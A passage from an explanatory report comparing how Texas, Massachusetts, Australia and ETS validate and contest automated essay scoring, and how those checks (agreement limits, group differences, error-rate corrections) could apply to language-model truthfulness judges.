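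Current truthfulness judges may change as much between versions as the essay markers did, but this is an inference. Sunkavalli limits the conclusions to essay scoring, where a model has to decide what a score of 600 means. A judge that compares a date with a reference answer has much less room for interpretation. Larger shifts are more likely when the judge has no reference answer, has to give partial credit, or must decide whether a vague answer is close enough.

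The evidence on languages is more direct, because Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested truthfulness judges. Their judges were small, and a current model would probably do better in Basque. It is an open question whether it would do equally well in every language, and a high score in English wouldn't show that it does.

These studies also don't show whether truthfulness judges treat groups of human writers differently. The harsh marks for learners' grammar suggest that a judge may reject more true statements when the English is clumsy, but the models in that study were asked to mark grammar, which a truthfulness judge should ignore. Researchers could test this by writing the same true and false claims in fluent and in learner English. They would know from the start which claims were true, so they would avoid ETS's problem of not knowing whether the machine or the people were wrong.

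## Records from scorers in use

Researchers ran nearly all the comparisons described so far, so they chose the texts and what to measure. Once real students' results depend on a scorer, teachers and school districts start checking it too, usually because a score looks wrong for a student they know. Texas has an unusually detailed public record of what followed such checks.

### A rise in zeros

A 2023 redesign of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the state's tests for students, added essays at every grade level. That December, the Texas Education Agency began using a program to score written answers, though people still score about a quarter of them. The number of essays that scored zero rose sharply in the first results, and critics blamed the program.

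The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency blamed other causes. In December 2022, students could score zero only by leaving the answer blank, but the new marking guide also gave a zero to essays with no coherent structure or evidence. Many of the December students were also retaking the exam. The new marking guide could explain both why December's scores were lower than the previous spring's and why they differed from the previous December's. Retakes could explain the first difference, but could explain the second only if the mix of students had changed.

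Districts had little chance to check the scores. In its letter *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), the Texas Education Agency offered them appointments to view essays that had scored zero. To keep the questions secret for later use, the agency would not discuss the scoring or accept rescoring requests at these appointments.

Better evidence came from the tests in April 2024. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* compares the program's scores with people's on a random sample of essays. In all eight grades, people gave more zeros for ideas than the program did. The gap was largest in fifth grade, where people gave zeros to 47% of the essays and the program gave zeros to 38%. This is evidence against the theory that the program was too quick to give zeros, but it comes from a later round of tests, after the contractor had retrained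 the program on new answers.

The comparison also leaves out the roughly 10% of essays that automatically received a zero under fixed rules, for example for having eight words or fewer or copying at least 80% of their text from the test. In its March letter, the agency had said that people scored essays flagged for reasons like these. According to the study, nobody scored them in April. The procedure may have changed between the two rounds, but a district relying on the letter would have believed that people were checking these zeros.

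### Three years of complaints

Parents and districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. They pay $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it rises. The 2025 increases in the table come from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), and the other figures come from Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026).

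| Spring reading tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | no figure | no figure |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | 21% |

Requests grew 23-fold in two years, but scoring didn't necessarily get worse. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about the process from one another and from the news. The falling success rate fits her explanation. Only 17% of the extra 43,000 requests in 2026 led to increases, about 7,100 in all, as we would expect if districts had begun to contest less obvious cases.

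The count for 2024 may also be incomplete. The Longview News-Journal reports that Dallas alone requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, which is more than the statewide total in the table. The Dallas figure may include other subjects or rounds of testing.

State officials emphasise how few scores change. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), San Angelo LIVE!'s reprint of Menchaca's article, reports that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026 and less than 0.5% of the written answers received a new score. That figure isn't an error rate, because requests amounted to only about 2% of the number of students tested and nobody rescored the rest in this process. The 21% success rate isn't one either, because districts chose the answers they thought most likely to gain marks. The agency also doesn't lower scores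 on review, so neither figure counts answers that scored too high.

### Whether people or the program made more mistakes

The program had originally given 58% of the scores raised in 2026, and people had given 42%. Because people gave only about a quarter of all scores, a score from a person was about twice as likely to be raised as one from the program.

Neither comparison shows which kind of marker makes more mistakes, partly because the number of contested scores from each kind is missing. The table shows how much that number matters, using 13,300 score increases and two hypothetical ways of splitting the requests between the kinds of marker.

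| Requests about the program's scores | Success rate, program's scores | Success rate, people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

People's scores did worse on review than the program's if districts contested both kinds in proportion to their numbers, but the program's scores did worse if they accounted for half of the requests.

People also receive harder answers. In spring 2024, more than half of the answers that people scored were sent to them because the program's score had a low confidence rating. When two people scored the essays among these answers for a quality such as ideas, they agreed about 12 percentage points less often than on a random sample. People's scores would therefore change on review more often than the program's, even if people scored equally hard answers just as reliably.

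### How many scores would rise anyway

Some scores would rise on review even if no marker tended to be harsh. Two fair markers often disagree about an essay, and the second score is as likely to be higher as lower, but Texas counts it only if it is higher.

The effect can be estimated from the random sample of spring 2024 essays in the agency's study. The program's score for ideas, out of six, exactly matched the human score on 49 to 59% of essays, depending on the grade. The average scores were nearly the same, so the human score must have been higher about as often as it was lower. A person would therefore have given a higher score to about 20 to 25% of essays.

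A statewide success rate of 21% is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong. Districts could have had a similar rate by contesting essays at random. The comparison is rough because some requests were about short answers, on which markers agree more often, and essays are also marked for grammar and spelling, so their totals have more chances to rise.

The 2025 third-grade results are much harder to explain this way. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the contested third-grade tests gained points. If rescoring were equally likely to raise or lower a score, no more than about half of a random selection of tests would gain points, so either schools were very good at finding underrated essays or the original scoring was faulty.

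The spring 2024 study showed no sign of this. In third grade, the program's score for ideas was within one point of the human score on 93% of essays, and every question met the agency's criteria. But each year's test has new questions, and good results on one essay question don't guarantee good results on another.

The automatic zeros are one possible cause. They were most common in third grade in 2024, at almost 16% of essays, and an essay that wrongly received one could gain many points on review. This is speculation, because the Dallas figures don't show how the essays were first scored. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde was still asking what had happened in third grade.

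### The agency's case

The Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025) explains why the agency turned to automated scoring. State law required more written questions, so the 2024 tests contained about 15.8 million written answers, and the agency had to report results within 21 days. The agency said that scoring every answer by hand would require four to five times as many human markers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. If the scoring program handled three-quarters of the answers, using people instead would have cost an extra $1.30 to $1.70 or so for each of those answers.

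That isn't much per answer, and appeals have costs too. About 51,000 requests in 2026 didn't raise a score. If the fee was still $50, districts and families owed about $2.6 million for them. But hand-scoring would delay everyone's results, while an appeal delays only one student's final result.

The court case began when five districts, later joined by another 28, sued to stop the state from publishing school ratings based partly on the 2024 scores. Their witnesses described results they couldn't explain, such as a fall of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science. The agency replied that these children had been in first grade when the pandemic closed their schools. Two members of the committee that advises Texas on testing defended automated scoring, and one of them, Andrew Ho of Harvard, testified that it did better than adding another human marker. The districts called no testing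 experts, and they lost the case in July 2025.

The ruling is weak evidence that the scores were accurate, since the court heard experts from only one side. But the opinion, as quoted in the Longview News-Journal, makes a good point that comparing a person's score with the program's can show that the two differ, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" That applies to most of the Texas figures, but it is less convincing for the third-grade tests because so many of the differences were large and in the same direction.

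### The students who benefit from appeals

Appeals have changed what happens to individual students. Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas submitted 59 tests for rescoring in 2025, and 22 scores rose. Seven students went from failing their English exam to passing it. Some avoided remedial classes as a result, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team.

The principal, Ben Jones, thought few parents at his school would risk $50 on a second opinion, since most of the families have low incomes. The district took the risk for them, so the same underrated essay could end up with different scores depending on where the student lives.

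Schools' reputations also depend on the scores. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that Arlington's first ratings for 2025 left out the results of 4,370 rescoring requests. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* later reported that six of the district's schools had gone up a letter grade and 38 others had gained points.

### Errors that nobody appealed

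Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, describes the Texas agency's annual review of questions that students answer with a number, a word or a short phrase. Experts reviewed more than 1.6 million reading exams and gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, roughly twice the number of scores raised on appeal that year. The automated engine had scored none of these answers. Even very short answers can be marked wrongly, and few families would pay $50 to contest one.

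In Massachusetts, by contrast, a third-grade teacher in Lowell discovered the problem when she read her students' essays and noticed that some of the scores didn't fit. NBC10 Boston reported in 2025 that automated scoring had given the wrong marks to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays in the state's school tests. Errors this rare hardly affect overall statistics. Even if each of those essays had lost four marks, the state's average would have fallen by less than 0.01 of a mark.

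### A trial that didn't lead to use

Australia tested automated scoring for its national school tests, known as NAPLAN, but never adopted it. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, describes the official trial, which used more than 11,000 essays on 12 questions. Experienced markers and a program called CRASE both scored the essays for ten qualities, such as ideas and punctuation. In the main study, CRASE's total scores typically correlated with human scores at 0.85, compared with 0.86 between two groups of human markers. CRASE did worst on a story question that the markers had also found hard to mark.

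The researchers also tried to fool CRASE into giving higher scores by making 46 changes to existing essays. CRASE's score rose substantially in 11 cases and the human markers' in 10, and the researchers concluded that manipulation was unlikely to produce undeserved marks. But only five of those cases were the same, so in six cases CRASE's score rose substantially and the human markers' did not. One trick that worked on CRASE was repeating paragraphs in a short, well-written essay, which had also worked on e-rater in 2001. The researchers planned to have such essays flagged for human markers.

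In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, Perelman had criticised an earlier pilot, which used a single question and tested the programs on only 339 essays. He was especially suspicious of one program that did very well on "ideas" without taking the question into account. The larger trial met some of his objections by using more questions and including stories. It still had too few essays to compare groups of students, a comparison Perelman had said was essential before any use of the programs.

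In January 2018, Australian media reported that state and federal education ministers had rejected automated marking for NAPLAN. Australia therefore has no record of complaints to compare with Texas's. The trial's good results can't show what would have happened in use, because the Texas program also met its criteria in the year before the third-grade problem.

### Audits of truthfulness judges

Developers of truthfulness judges don't appear to publish yearly counts of contested and corrected verdicts like the Texas figures. The closest equivalents are a few audits by researchers, such as EMBER, Zhu's test with missing claims and the hand checks by Amatya and colleagues. The error rates they report vary widely. Amatya and colleagues disagreed with 3% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim, but 45% of their relevance filter's decisions to remove one.

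The rates can't be ranked because they are shares of different things. They also don't describe graders in regular use, since each audit examined one set of answers at one time. But in most of these audits, unlike in the Texas appeals, the researchers looked for mistakes whether or not anyone had complained, so they could also find answers that the judge had treated too generously.

### Who would complain about a judge

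Students with low scores have a reason to complain, and so do their parents and schools. A company whose model does badly on a benchmark has a similar reason, and it can publicly dispute the rejected answers it thinks were correct. It has no such reason to dispute false answers that the judge accepted.

The EMBER figures for plain answers show what would happen if a benchmark allowed appeals on the same terms as Texas. GPT-4 gave 844 correct answers and 156 wrong ones. GPT-4o, as the judge, failed about 62 of the correct answers and passed 28 of the wrong ones, for a score of 81.0%. If OpenAI contested all 190 rejected answers, human reviewers who made no mistakes would restore 62, or about a third, which is close to Dallas's success rate. GPT-4's score would rise to 87.2%. Since 84.4% of its answers were correct, the score would go from 3.4 points too low to 2.8 points too high, even though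 every correction was right.

Appeals would also distort comparisons between companies, because a company with more staff could contest more verdicts. Dallas had a similar advantage, since it could take a financial risk that many families couldn't.

During training, a judge's mistakes may draw no complaint. If the judge rejects a true answer, training makes similar answers less likely, and the model has no way to get a second opinion. If the judge accepts a false answer, training makes similar answers more likely. Researchers sometimes notice these mistakes by reading the answers, as Chen and colleagues did with the answer about Leon Wildes, but they can read only a small share of what a model writes in training.

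The people most likely to be harmed are those who later use the model and believe its false answers. They never see the judge's verdicts, whereas a teacher in Lowell could compare an essay with its score. Even if a user reports a false answer, the report doesn't show whether a judge once rewarded the model for similar answers.

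## How testing agencies validate automated scores

In Texas and Massachusetts, teachers and districts found doubtful scores after students had received them. Testing agencies also check a scorer before they use it and while it is scoring, which should leave fewer mistakes for teachers to find. Many agencies take their numerical limits for these checks from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, which the ETS researchers Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. Its guidelines are meant for programs that complement human markers on high-stakes tests.

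### Evidence before a scorer is used

Williamson and colleagues ask for evidence on how well automated scoring fits the test's purpose, how closely it agrees with human markers, how its scores relate to other measures, how it performs across tasks, and how it affects different groups.

An agency can judge a scoring program's fit with a test before it collects any scores, by comparing what the program measures with what the test is for. This comparison would rule out e-rater for a history exam that gives marks for correct facts, but it won't reveal a proxy that nobody knows the program uses. According to ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide for its own tests and the wider industry, complex models such as deep neural networks provide less evidence of fit because they are less transparent.

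Testing agencies can check whether a scorer has learned only the markers' habits by comparing its scores with other measures, such as the multiple-choice section of the same test. If its scores match the markers' but are less closely related to other evidence of writing skill than the markers' scores are, it has probably copied something irrelevant. This check misses influences that affect both measures. For example, a student who reads English slowly may do badly on both the essay and the multiple-choice questions.

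Agencies test a scorer on many questions to see how it performs across tasks. For *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012), Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues built some models for single questions, some for all questions of one type, and some with shared weights but a separate starting level for each question. Results for each question can show that a shared model works badly on one of them, but not how the model will do with different candidates. ETS warns against assuming that results from trial candidates, who have little reason to try hard, will hold in a real examination.

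### The numerical limits

Agreement and group effects are the parts of the framework with well-known thresholds. As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, agencies commonly require a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation of at least 0.70 between automated and human scores. They also require this QWK to be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters, and the standardized mean difference (SMD) between automated and human scores to be smaller than 0.15. For groups of candidates, ETS gives the usual SMD limit as 0.10 or 0.15.

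Casabianca and colleagues justify 0.70 on the grounds that its square is 0.49, so a scorer at that level accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. ETS adds that 0.70 is a common minimum for agreement between two people, and that experience suggests the limits have prevented serious problems. The argument from experience is fairly weak, because an agency that relies on these statistics may not notice problems they fail to detect.

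Each limit detects a different fault. If two people agree at 0.88 and a scorer agrees with them at 0.72, the scorer passes the first limit but fails the second, because it is much worse than the markers it might replace. The SMD detects a scorer that is too harsh or too lenient overall, but it misses errors that cancel out.

A scorer can pass overall but fail for one group. Suppose an agency tests one on 1,000 essays, each marked by two people. The human scores have a standard deviation of 1. For 900 candidates, the human and machine averages are both 3.60. For the other 100, who come from one country, the human average is 3.20 and the machine average is 3.50.

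| Check | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between scorer and person | At least 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Loss compared with two people, whose QWK is 0.80 | Less than 0.10 | 0.03 |
| SMD, all 1,000 candidates | Within 0.15 | +0.03 |
| SMD, the 900 candidates | Within 0.10 or 0.15 | 0.00 |
| SMD, the 100 candidates | Within 0.10 or 0.15 | **+0.30** |

The smaller group makes up a tenth of the sample, so its gap of 0.30 moves the overall SMD by only 0.03. If the other scores were right on average, the group's gap could reach 1.5 standard deviations before the overall SMD reached its limit. Overall figures hid a large gap in a real case, the GRE essays from mainland China that Ramineni and Williamson studied.

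A group check needs enough essays to be useful. With 100 essays, the margin of error on this gap is about 0.13, so the true gap is almost certainly above 0.15. With 20 essays, the margin would be about 0.28, and the true gap could be close to zero. The check also misses gaps for any group the agency didn't think to compare.

### Correcting for errors in human scores

The 2012 limits compare a scorer with individual human scores, which contain mistakes. If markers often disagree, even a perfect scorer will seem inaccurate. ETS researchers therefore prefer to compare a scorer with the *true score*, the average that an essay would get from all possible trained markers. Nobody can observe a true score, but the disagreement between two markers shows how far individual scores tend to differ from it.

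The usual measure is the *proportional reduction in mean-squared error* (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting true scores) / (variance of true scores)

The PRMSE is 1 if the scorer predicts true scores perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than giving every essay the average score. In the example, the human scores have a variance of 1 and the two markers correlate at 0.80, so true scores have a variance of 0.80 and the markers' errors have a variance of 0.20. Suppose the average squared difference between the scorer and a marker is 0.42. Subtracting the marker's error variance of 0.20 leaves 0.22, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.22/0.80, or 0.725.

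ETS recommends a minimum of 0.70 in most cases, and about 0.95 if an agency wants to use machine and human scores interchangeably. The invented scorer therefore passes the 0.70 minimum too, and its problem with one group goes undetected.

The correction can change the verdict on a real scoring engine. In one of ETS's case studies, two people agreed at 0.79 and the existing engine agreed with people at 0.72. The engine passed both of the 2012 limits on agreement, but its PRMSE was only 0.66. An upgraded engine agreed with people at 0.78 and had a PRMSE of 0.76. Its scores still varied too little, with a standard deviation of 0.75 compared with 0.96 for human scores, and it gave fewer scores at the top and bottom of the scale than people did. Agencies need to compare the full distributions of scores to notice this.

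Casabianca and colleagues report a more extreme conflict, in which one question had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. If all three figures came from the same scores, a QWK that high would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.4. The calculations therefore probably used different samples, or one used rounded scores and another didn't, and such differences can decide whether a scorer passes.

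PRMSE also requires at least some essays with two human scores, which cost more to collect. In the English test that Casabianca and colleagues analysed, 568 of 11,532 candidates had them. The correction removes only errors that vary from one marker to another. If every marker gives too much credit for length, the true score includes that error, and an automated scorer with the same fault can have a PRMSE close to 1.

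### How strictly ETS applies the limits

ETS treats the limits as prompts for a closer look and expects experts to weigh all the evidence together. One of its case studies applies this approach to five short-answer questions on a test with limited consequences. The engine gave the only score for each answer.

| Question | QWK, two people | QWK, engine and person | SMD | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
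| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.148 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | +0.004 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.112 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.109 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.013 | 0.82 |

All five questions met the 0.15 limit on the standardized mean difference (SMD), but only question 5 had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) above 0.70. It is reasonable to accept somewhat lower QWKs on these questions, because they were worth at most one or two points and QWK tends to be lower on short scales.

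The testing programme rejected question 1. Its standardised mean difference (SMD) for one large ethnic group was 0.145, just inside the 0.15 limit, but reviewers found its wording troublesome and its other statistics were poor. They accepted an SMD of 0.12 on another question because the group was small and they found nothing unfair in it. On SMD alone, both questions would have passed a fixed limit of 0.15 and failed one of 0.10.

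Agencies can also use judgement to excuse weak results. ETS calls the results for question 4 less than desirable, but says that questions 2, 3 and 5 raised no major concerns. In the same guide, ETS describes a minimum of 0.80 for this test, on a measure closely related to PRMSE. Only question 5, at 0.83, would have met it. ETS also says that scoring engines are nearly always too inaccurate when agreement between two human raters is below 0.60, as it was on questions 2, 3 and 4.

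ETS advises an agency and its contractors to agree on the limits before they see any results, so that they can't choose limits to fit those results. It suggests stricter limits when a test has serious consequences, when a single essay makes up much of the total score, or when there is little evidence besides agreement with human scores.

### Sharing the scoring between people and machines

Once an agency has accepted a scorer, it has to decide how much the machine's score will count. It can use the machine's score only to check a human score, average the two, or report the machine's score alone.

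Suppose an essay deserves a 3 but contains enough padding for the engine to give it a 5. If the engine were the only scorer, the candidate would get a 5. If the engine's score were used only to check human scores, the gap between its 5 and a marker's 3 would bring in a second marker, who would also give a 3, and the candidate would get a 3. One testing programme in ETS's guide instead averages the human and engine scores, and adds another marker when the first two scores differ by more than a point. Under that rule, the candidate would get (3 + 3 + 5)/3, or 3.67. If the padding had raised the engine's score only to 4, no second marker would have read the essay, and the candidate would have got 3.5.

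ETS prefers averaging the marker's and the engine's scores when there is good evidence for the engine, because the combined score is usually more reliable. It suggests using the engine as a check on the marker when the evidence is less clear. A check can catch a marker's careless score on one essay, but not an error that the marker and the engine both make.

If answers are scored only by machine, ETS wants separate programs to detect unusual ones, such as memorised or off-topic answers, and people to keep scoring a sample. It tells agencies to test the detectors with answers known to be unusual. Such tests can show that a detector has stopped working, but they don't cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

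### The Texas procedure

Texas relies on its engine much more heavily than the GRE did. In spring 2024, the engine gave the final score to 71.8% of 9.7 million written answers in the state's reading tests. The Texas Education Agency and its contractor, Cambium Assessment, have published the procedure in detail.

Cambium first trained the engine on answers from tests in 2022 and 2023. During the April tests, it sent a random sample of about 10% of answers to human markers. A few days after the tests closed, it used some of these answers to retrain the engine, then rescored everything. Retraining can correct for students who write differently from those in earlier years, but not for new habits among the markers, because the engine learns those too.

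Two people had agreed on the score for most of the answers used in retraining. Choosing such answers removes some human mistakes from the training data, but it also removes many borderline answers, where examples would help an engine most. Cambium used 70% of the answers to train the engine's models and 15% to combine the models, and kept the last 15% for testing.

The engine also had to flag doubtful scores. Cambium trained another model to estimate how likely each score was to match a person's, and sent the least certain tenth to human markers. Both the original and the retrained engine could select essays this way, so the share sent to people because of doubtful scores rose above a tenth, to 16.5%.

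This check found essays that were difficult for both the engine and human markers to score. For grammar and spelling in tenth grade, the QWK between the engine and people was 0.82 on the random sample but 0.38 on the low-confidence essays. The QWK between two people fell from 0.69 to 0.32. Sending low-confidence essays to people therefore replaces doubtful machine scores with human scores that are somewhat doubtful too. It also misses scoring errors that the engine makes with high confidence. For example, a memorised essay that closely resembles good essays could get both a high score and a high confidence rating.

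Other answers went to expert markers because they looked unusual, for example because many of their words did not appear in the training answers. The experts gave a zero to nearly all the essays with unfamiliar vocabulary, and Cambium suggested that people might not need to read such answers in future. That would save money, but it would remove the safeguard for a student who had a good reason to use unfamiliar words.

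Two people scored every essay that the system sent to ordinary markers, and neither saw the engine's score. If their scores differed by more than a point on ideas or on grammar and spelling, an expert decided. Only a quarter of the short answers sent to people got a second reading. Second readings catch one marker's lapses but not a misunderstanding that all the markers picked up in training.

### What the Texas checks found

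For essays, Texas required a QWK of at least 0.70 and an SMD within 0.15. For short answers, it applied the 2012 limits on loss and SMD. It also required the engine's rate of exact agreement with human scorers to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two human scorers. Cambium reported that every question met these criteria on the full random sample.

For one tenth-grade question, whether the engine passed depended on the sample. Two people gave the same score to 84.1% of answers. The engine and a person agreed on 77.0% of the answers Cambium had kept back for testing, which was 7.1 points lower, and the engine failed. They agreed on 79.5% of the full random sample, 4.6 points lower than the two people, and the engine passed. But 29% of that sample had already been used to retrain or test the engine, so it wasn't an independent test.

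The same question failed for some groups even on the full sample. Among students still learning English, the engine agreed with a human scorer on 77.8% of answers, while two human scorers agreed with each other on 83.6%. That 5.8-point shortfall exceeded the limit, as did the 5.5-point shortfall for boys. Cambium recorded both failures and still concluded that the scoring was accurate, reliable and fair. That may be a reasonable judgement about a small excess on one question, but people who read only the summary wouldn't know that a judgement had been needed.

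Whether a question passes the check for groups can depend on the limit chosen. On one third-grade question in Texas, the engine's scores were too high by 0.13 standard deviations overall, and by 0.11 to 0.15 in each of the seven groups the state compared. The question passed for every group at the state's limit of 0.15 but would have failed for every group at 0.10. Yet the engine's errors were similar across the groups, so it treated them almost equally.

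ETS also uses a comparison that separates general leniency from differences between groups. It measures how many standard deviations each human score is from the human average, and each machine score from the machine average, which removes any leniency towards everyone. For the third-grade question, the remaining differences would be only about 0.02. An agency needs both comparisons, because this one can't detect general leniency.

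Texas didn't publish PRMSE figures. A rough calculation from its tables gives values between about 0.78 and 0.92 for essays, well above ETS's minimum but below the 0.95 it recommends for interchangeable scores. Texas still treats the scores as interchangeable, since one student's final essay score may come from a person and another's from the engine. The essay is only one part of each test, which limits the effect on a student's result.

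Families and districts can also request rescoring, which can find a single essay that was scored too low, even if the error wouldn't affect any average. It misses essays that were scored too high, because nobody contests those.

### Checks for drift

During the Texas tests, Cambium and the agency reviewed four reports every day on how many answers had been sent to human scorers and how closely the engine's scores matched theirs. ETS recommends similar monitoring. A sudden rise in zeros, or in answers the engine can't score, may indicate a technical fault or a new kind of answer.

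Rare faults are much harder to detect this way. Suppose one essay in 1,000 uses a trick that raises its score by three points. A random sample of 30,000 essays would include about 30 of them, but they would raise the average machine score by only 0.003.

When human and machine scores diverge, the agency still has to work out why. An unchanged engine always gives the same essay the same score, so ETS uses it to check whether human markers' standards are shifting. Suppose both averages were 3.50 last year, and this year the markers average 3.30 while the engine still averages 3.50. The markers may have become harsher, or students may have learned to write essays that the engine overrates.

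An anchor set, a fixed group of essays with established scores, can separate these explanations. The agency mixes last year's essays in with the new ones and asks its markers to score them again. If essays that used to average 3.50 now average 3.30, the markers are scoring more harshly. If they still average 3.50, the new essays are probably the cause. ETS monitors its markers in a similar way, using essays whose scores experienced markers have agreed on.

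The agency must keep the anchor set secret, or markers may remember the scores. The set can't reveal a fault that was already present when the agency first scored the essays, and it won't include tricks that appeared later. The agency therefore also needs a fresh random sample of essays.

### Professional guidance and public authorities

Much of the general guidance comes from professional bodies. The main American reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations of researchers and psychologists jointly published in 2014. ETS presents its own guide as a supplement to the *Standards*, and cites both the *Standards* and the International Test Commission's guidelines to support basing decisions on several kinds of evidence.

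In a short technical brief, ACT (2021), the organisation behind an American college admission test, directs readers to existing standards and published frameworks for automated scoring, whereas ETS explains how to choose limits and what records to keep. An agency could follow either and still have to decide for itself how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

ETS also asks agencies to publish a plain description of how they produce scores, including the features an engine uses and how its developers trained it. ETS says this is consistent with the Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation on algorithms and human rights. The description lets outsiders question the method, but they need the results to judge how well it works.

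In the official research for Australia's national school tests, Lazendic and colleagues argued that researchers can evaluate automated scoring fairly only if they define what the writing test measures and how the scoring relates to it. They thought much of the debate among researchers had neglected this. Education ministers nevertheless rejected automated marking.

Outsiders can find out what these bodies recommend much more easily than whether agencies follow the recommendations. ETS asks for reasonable effort and says its guide isn't a checklist. It also acknowledges that clients may set the limits and control parts of the scoring. Texas is unusual in publishing enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the results. Even so, the Texas agency's letter to districts and its later study differed on who scored essays with copied text.

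## Applying test-agency checks to truthfulness judges

Most of the checks that testing agencies use would also work on truthfulness judges, if people can label a sample of answers as true or false. A developer can treat the judge as the scoring engine and each language model it assesses as a group of candidates.

### Checking the judge's instructions

A developer can start checking whether a language-model judge fits the construct by reading its instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three small models answer the same 300 questions, and people labelled the 900 answers as correct or incorrect. Seven other language models or versions of the same ones then judged the answers against short reference answers. One set of instructions in effect told the judges to reject anything the reference didn't support, while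 another told them to reject only contradictions and false details. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, on the Seine", a judge following the first set would reject a correct answer.

GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 correct answers from Mistral 7B with the first instructions and 40 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 and 24, so it seems to have interpreted the first instructions more loosely. Both models are capable, which suggests that a developer can't count on a capable judge to make up for instructions that describe the wrong construct.

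### Treating each model as a group

ETS compares scores group by group, and the same comparison reveals the problem with the judge that ranked models A and B in the wrong order. The judge passes 579 of their 800 answers and 580 are true, so its overall pass rate is almost exactly right. But the standardized mean difference is +0.19 for A and −0.20 for B, both outside the usual limit of ±0.15. The judge's kappa of 0.63 would also fall below a test agency's minimum of 0.70, but kappa doesn't show which model the judge scores too high.

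A developer who knows the judge's error rates can then apply the correction from the ranking example, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Its usual form has *sensitivity*, the share of true answers that the judge passes, and *specificity*, the share of false answers that it rejects:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With separate error rates for each model, it recovers the true rates of 70% for A and 75% for B.

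A developer might try to save money by pooling the labels from both models. The pooled sensitivity is 0.898 and the pooled specificity 0.736, which would give A a corrected rate of 82% and B one of 63%. A's false lead would grow from 12 points to 19. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of such errors:

error in corrected rate = [θ(*s* − *s*₀) − (1 − θ)(*t* − *t*₀)] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1)

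Here θ is the model's true rate, *s* and *t* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for that model, and *s*₀ and *t*₀ are the values the developer used. For B, the pooled rates give an error of (−0.036 − 0.041)/0.635, or −12 points. The denominator is smaller for a worse judge, so borrowed error rates cause the largest errors when the judge most needs correcting.

The answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected show the same problem with real models. The table gives GPT-5.4's results with the better instructions, calculated from the published counts.

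| Model answering | Correct, according to people | Correct, according to GPT-5.4 | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.0% | 62.3% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.3% | 53.0% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.0% | 41.3% | 27.2% | 11.1% |

Someone who checked the judge only on Gemma's answers would find its average almost exactly right. Correcting Mistral's score with Gemma's error rates would lower it from 41% to 35%, which is further from the 49% that people found.

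A judge's error rates can differ between models because the models write differently. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognised 84 to 88% of the successes among the shortest records of an agent's actions, but only 18 to 48% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since longer tasks may also be harder to judge. Either way, a developer can't assume that error rates measured on one model's short answers apply to another model's long ones.

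### How many labels a correction needs

The corrected rate is uncertain because the developer has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

where *p* is the reported rate, *n* is the number of answers judged, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of true and false answers that people labelled. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. With very few labels, the result can be absurd. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that when specificity rested on three labels, three of four corrected rates fell below zero.

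Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen answers from each model, and the judge assesses another 400. The table compares three ways of estimating the true rates, with 95% margins of error.

| Method | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the 100 labels and ignore the judge | ±9.0 points | ±8.5 points |
| Correct the judge's score with the error rates from the labels | ±13.7 points | ±10.9 points |
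| Use the labels, then adjust the result with the judge's verdicts | ±7.5 points | ±6.7 points |

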